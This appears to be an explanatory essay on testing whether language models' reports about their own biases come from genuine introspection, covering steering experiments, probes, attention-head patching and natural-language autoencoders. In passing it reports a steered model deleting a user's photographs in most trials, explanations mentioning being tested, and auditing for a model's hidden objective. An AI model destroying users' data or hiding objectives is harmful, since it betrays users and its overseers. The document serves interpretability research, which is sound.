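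Another check is to leave the bias alone and change the examples in the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous paper under review for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, does this for questions about hypothetical steering. The researchers first steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to questions such as "How do you feel right now?" They then asked the unsteered models to predict their answers under, for instance, joy steering. In some conditions the prompt included four example answers that actually came from anger steering.

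They scored each prediction by the words it shared with the real answers:

score = overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the named emotion's answer

A positive score means that the prediction resembled the misleading examples' emotion more than the one in the question.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
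| From the wrong emotion, unlabelled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| From the wrong emotion, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| From the wrong emotion, labelled as the right one | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The last two rows used a different answer format, so they are best compared with each other. The misleading examples shifted all three models' predictions, even though the steering named in the question stayed the same. When the prompt labelled the examples correctly, the effect almost disappeared.

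I don't think this shows much about introspection on a current state, because the model making the prediction wasn't steered and had no altered state to examine. It was also reasonable for it to use examples that the prompt presented as its own answers. The first row is more damaging because a perfect prediction would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so even without misleading examples the models could barely predict their own answers.

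The method is still useful for a real pull. We could show our model a few replies in which an assistant complains of being pulled towards bluntness, then ask the model about its own pull. If it reports a pull towards bluntness but hedges as much as before, its report is based on the prompt. This complements the test by Singh and colleagues in which the prompt supplied an obsession.

### What could a reader of the same text report?

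Next we give a second model everything the first one could read and ask it whether the first has a pull towards hedging. If the second model's answer is yes as often as the first's, the first model's report doesn't meet the privileged-access criterion.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, builds this comparison into a general test. He takes a question from an ordinary benchmark, alters one part of the network while the model processes it, and asks the model whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of thing changed. He compares the answers with those from three other conditions:

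- sham runs, in which he alters nothing
- runs with a random disturbance, ideally one that changes the output equally
- an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text

He tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. He measured how well they detected alterations by the probability that a trial with an alteration gets a higher score for "something changed" than a trial without one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials from the two models he tested most. Qwen2.5-7B practically never reported a change. In a smaller set of trials, Mistral 7B reported one 95 per cent of the time after an alteration and 89 per cent of the time without one.

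The activations contained the information needed to report the alterations. A linear probe trained on them distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen to report one kind of alteration, the model detected all 100 new examples and gave no false positives in 100 sham runs.

Untrained Qwen did show one sign of the alteration. When it denied that anything had happened, its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 otherwise. The alteration may have made it less sure of everything, but the result is a good reason to record confidence and token probabilities as well as the answer.

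Ferrara zeroed or scaled activations, added noise to them or replaced them with others. Most of these alterations had no meaning, so the models had no concept to notice. Earlier experiments had found that models rarely detect random vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can detect a bias with recognisable content, such as hedging.

Ferrara's follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), is closer to our case. He steered models along a direction that other researchers had extracted from descriptions of pain. The models worked on a neutral task while steered and then answered a question about whether anything had changed. In one condition he reapplied the steering to the task and the answer, and in the other the model saw only the text it had written. Across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, a model named the emotion when the steering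 was reapplied but not from the text alone in only two trials.

However, the state had large effects on behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction, but in only 16 to 29 per cent under a sadness direction. A probe could distinguish the two states almost perfectly. So an internal bias can affect what a model does without ever appearing in what it says about itself.

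"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. In 160 completions of "I feel:", the steered models never used words for physical pain but often used words such as "guilty" and "worthless". The list of possible reports had no option for guilt. The missing option can't explain most of the failures, because the models usually answered that nothing had changed. But it shows why we should establish what a direction does before we mark a report as wrong.

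### Raising and lowering the bias

If the model's report depends on its hedging bias, a stronger bias should produce a stronger report. We would ask the model to rate its pull from 0 to 9 with the hedging direction removed, at its normal level, and doubled. We would again use the expected rating instead of the single digit the model writes.

Some earlier studies report changing this sort of state. *U-Space* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for ambiguity made a model lose confidence in part of its reasoning. In *Don't Ask*, steering along directions for emotional states changed the models' ratings as expected in 25 of 32 cases.

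But a rating can also rise because steering changes the answer directly. A model steered towards hedging may prefer middling numbers, or may see hedging everywhere. We can check for the first problem by also asking the model how direct its answers are, since that rating should move the opposite way. For the second, Ferrara asked steered models to judge a neutral passage someone else wrote. At high strengths, they named pain for the passage about as often as for themselves. But in 6 of 20 comparisons, they named sadness or fear more often for themselves, by 2 to 30 percentage points. We should therefore have our model rate the hedging in a stranger's text under the same steering. Its rating of its own hedging should change much more.

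We also need to steer the model with unrelated directions for comparison. Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 random directions of equal length in two small Llama models. Steering towards the emotional state changed the rating more than any random direction did in four of eight cases, but in the other four at least one random direction had as large an effect. Even beating all 20 is only moderate evidence, since it would happen by chance 1 time in 21.

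It is better to match the random direction to the targeted one by effect than by length, because a random direction of equal length usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one. For two models, Ferrara adjusted the random direction to change the next-token probabilities by about as much as the targeted one. The match was close for Qwen (0.231 against 0.234 on his measure of change), but the random direction had too large an effect on Mistral (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, he used an unadjusted direction. Most of the models reported a change more often after the random disturbance than after the targeted one, so their reports seem to be triggered by disruption in general. For hedging, it would be sensible to add directions for related traits such as politeness, which might disturb the model in similar ways.

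### Looking for the path to the report

Even a report that follows the bias closely could come from the bias acting directly on the answer. We can test this by looking for parts of the network that carry information about the bias to the report but don't cause the hedging. The attention heads in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* suggest how to search. In that study, activations at earlier layers indicated whether a model would report a disturbance, and activations at later layers indicated which word it would name, so the two kinds of information may need separate searches.

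We would run the model normally but, as it begins its report, replace the outputs of a few candidate heads with their outputs from a run without the hedging direction. We would also make the same replacement while the model answers ordinary questions. If the model stops reporting the pull but still hedges on the ordinary questions, those heads probably help carry the information to the report. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads should have little effect.

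Another tool can suggest what the model represents before it writes anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

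E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to contain information about the activation. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The researchers validated the explanations partly by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the explanation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they rewrote evaluation questions to look more like real use. In all eleven evaluations, the explanations then mentioned being tested as often as before or less often. An auditing agent with the tool could also discover a model's hidden objective without access to its training data.

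For our test, we would read the verbalizer's explanations of activations from just before the model answers an easy question. This has an advantage over asking the model, because the verbalizer is given only one activation and can't use the whole conversation to guess. An explanation that mentions caution is evidence for the content claim, but it doesn't show that the model used the same information when it reported a pull.

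The verbalizer can also confabulate. Given a text on Korean history, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims of this kind, and further training didn't make them rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. So consistency is useful evidence here, but the researchers know this only because they could check the claims against the text. They can't check claims about what the model is thinking in this way.

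Confabulation occurs partly because the training rewards recovering the activation and doesn't require a true description. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify a tall man. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can add plausible inferences of its own.

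The verbalizer may mention hedging too readily, because before the main training it learns from summaries that Claude wrote, and the instructions for those summaries gave hedging language as an example of something to mention. We should therefore count how often it mentions hedging before blunt answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately, which seems right when we care about only one of them.

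Newer versions reduce the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reconstructor's single prediction with a model of the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. Training the verbalizer with that model limited the growth of confabulation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced false claims, but found that extended training can make the explanations worse for some auditing tasks.

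### Two invented results

The table shows how the tests might turn out for two models that hedge equally and report the pull equally often. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on easy questions | 30% | 30% |
| Hedges on easy questions, hedging direction removed | 12% | 12% |
| Reports a pull towards hedging | 90% | 90% |
| Reports that pull, hedging direction removed | 88% | 25% |
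| Reports a plausible pull that it doesn't have | 70% | 8% |
| Second model says it has a pull towards hedging | 90% | 55% |
| Rating of its own pull with direction removed / normal / doubled | 6.9 / 7.0 / 7.1 | 3.2 / 5.9 / 7.8 |
| Rating of hedging in a stranger's text, same three settings | 5.0 / 5.1 / 5.1 | 4.8 / 5.1 / 5.4 |
| Rating of its own pull under random directions of equal impact | 6.8 to 7.2 | 5.6 to 6.1 |
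| Reports the pull after replacement of candidate heads | 89% | 32% |

In both models, removing one direction cuts hedging on easy questions by more than half, so the content claim holds. Model A's report is accurate, but it is only 0.90/0.88, or 1.02, times as likely with the hedging direction as without it, so it gives almost no evidence of whether the direction is active. Model A also claims pulls it doesn't have, and another model would have guessed the same. Model A has probably learned that assistants talk this way.

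Model B's report is 3.6 times as likely when the direction is active. If we had initially put the probability that the direction was active at 0.2, one report would raise it to 0.47. The ratings rise with the bias and hardly respond to random directions. With the direction removed, the model still recognises hedging in other people's text, so the model hasn't just lost the concept. Replacing the heads removes most of the reports, and we would want to confirm that it leaves the hedging at 30 per cent.

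This would be good evidence for the access claim, if access means that the report depends on the bias through an internal route. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that something on that route represents the bias rather than merely passing along its effects.

### What can you do with only a chat window?

A user can fill in several rows of the table, but can't remove a direction or replace the output of a head. Filling in those rows takes a few dozen easy questions, each asked in a new chat with any memory feature switched off. If the model hedges on 12 of 40, its true rate of hedging on such questions is probably between 18 and 45 per cent. Asking other models the same questions gives a rough baseline, though it can't show how much this model would hedge without its bias.

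The user can then ask about the pull in more new chats, vary the wording, and include questions about plausible pulls that the model's answers show no sign of. Ten questions of this last kind are too few for much confidence, because a model that claims none of the ten pulls could still have a false-report rate of 26 per cent. The user can also ask a different company's model what habits the first one probably has, and ask the first model again after showing it a few examples of an assistant complaining of the opposite pull.

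A more demanding test is to have the model predict which subjects it will hedge on most, then count its hedges on each. If its predictions are more accurate than the other model's, it may have specific information about itself, though perhaps only as a stored description, like GPT-4o's description of Macbeth's preferences in flats.

The cause claim needs no test. A patient user can find fairly good evidence that the model has the habit it describes, which is most of the content claim, but can't show what the model would have said without that habit. A user can't confirm the access claim, because even a model that passes all of these tests could be repeating an accurate description it learned in training. But a user may find good reasons to doubt the access claim, for example if the model claims every pull it is asked about.

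People who want to go further can use an open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try these in a browser on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. A user can read an explanation of the activation just before a hedge and check how often the same words appear in explanations of activations before an answer with no hedge.
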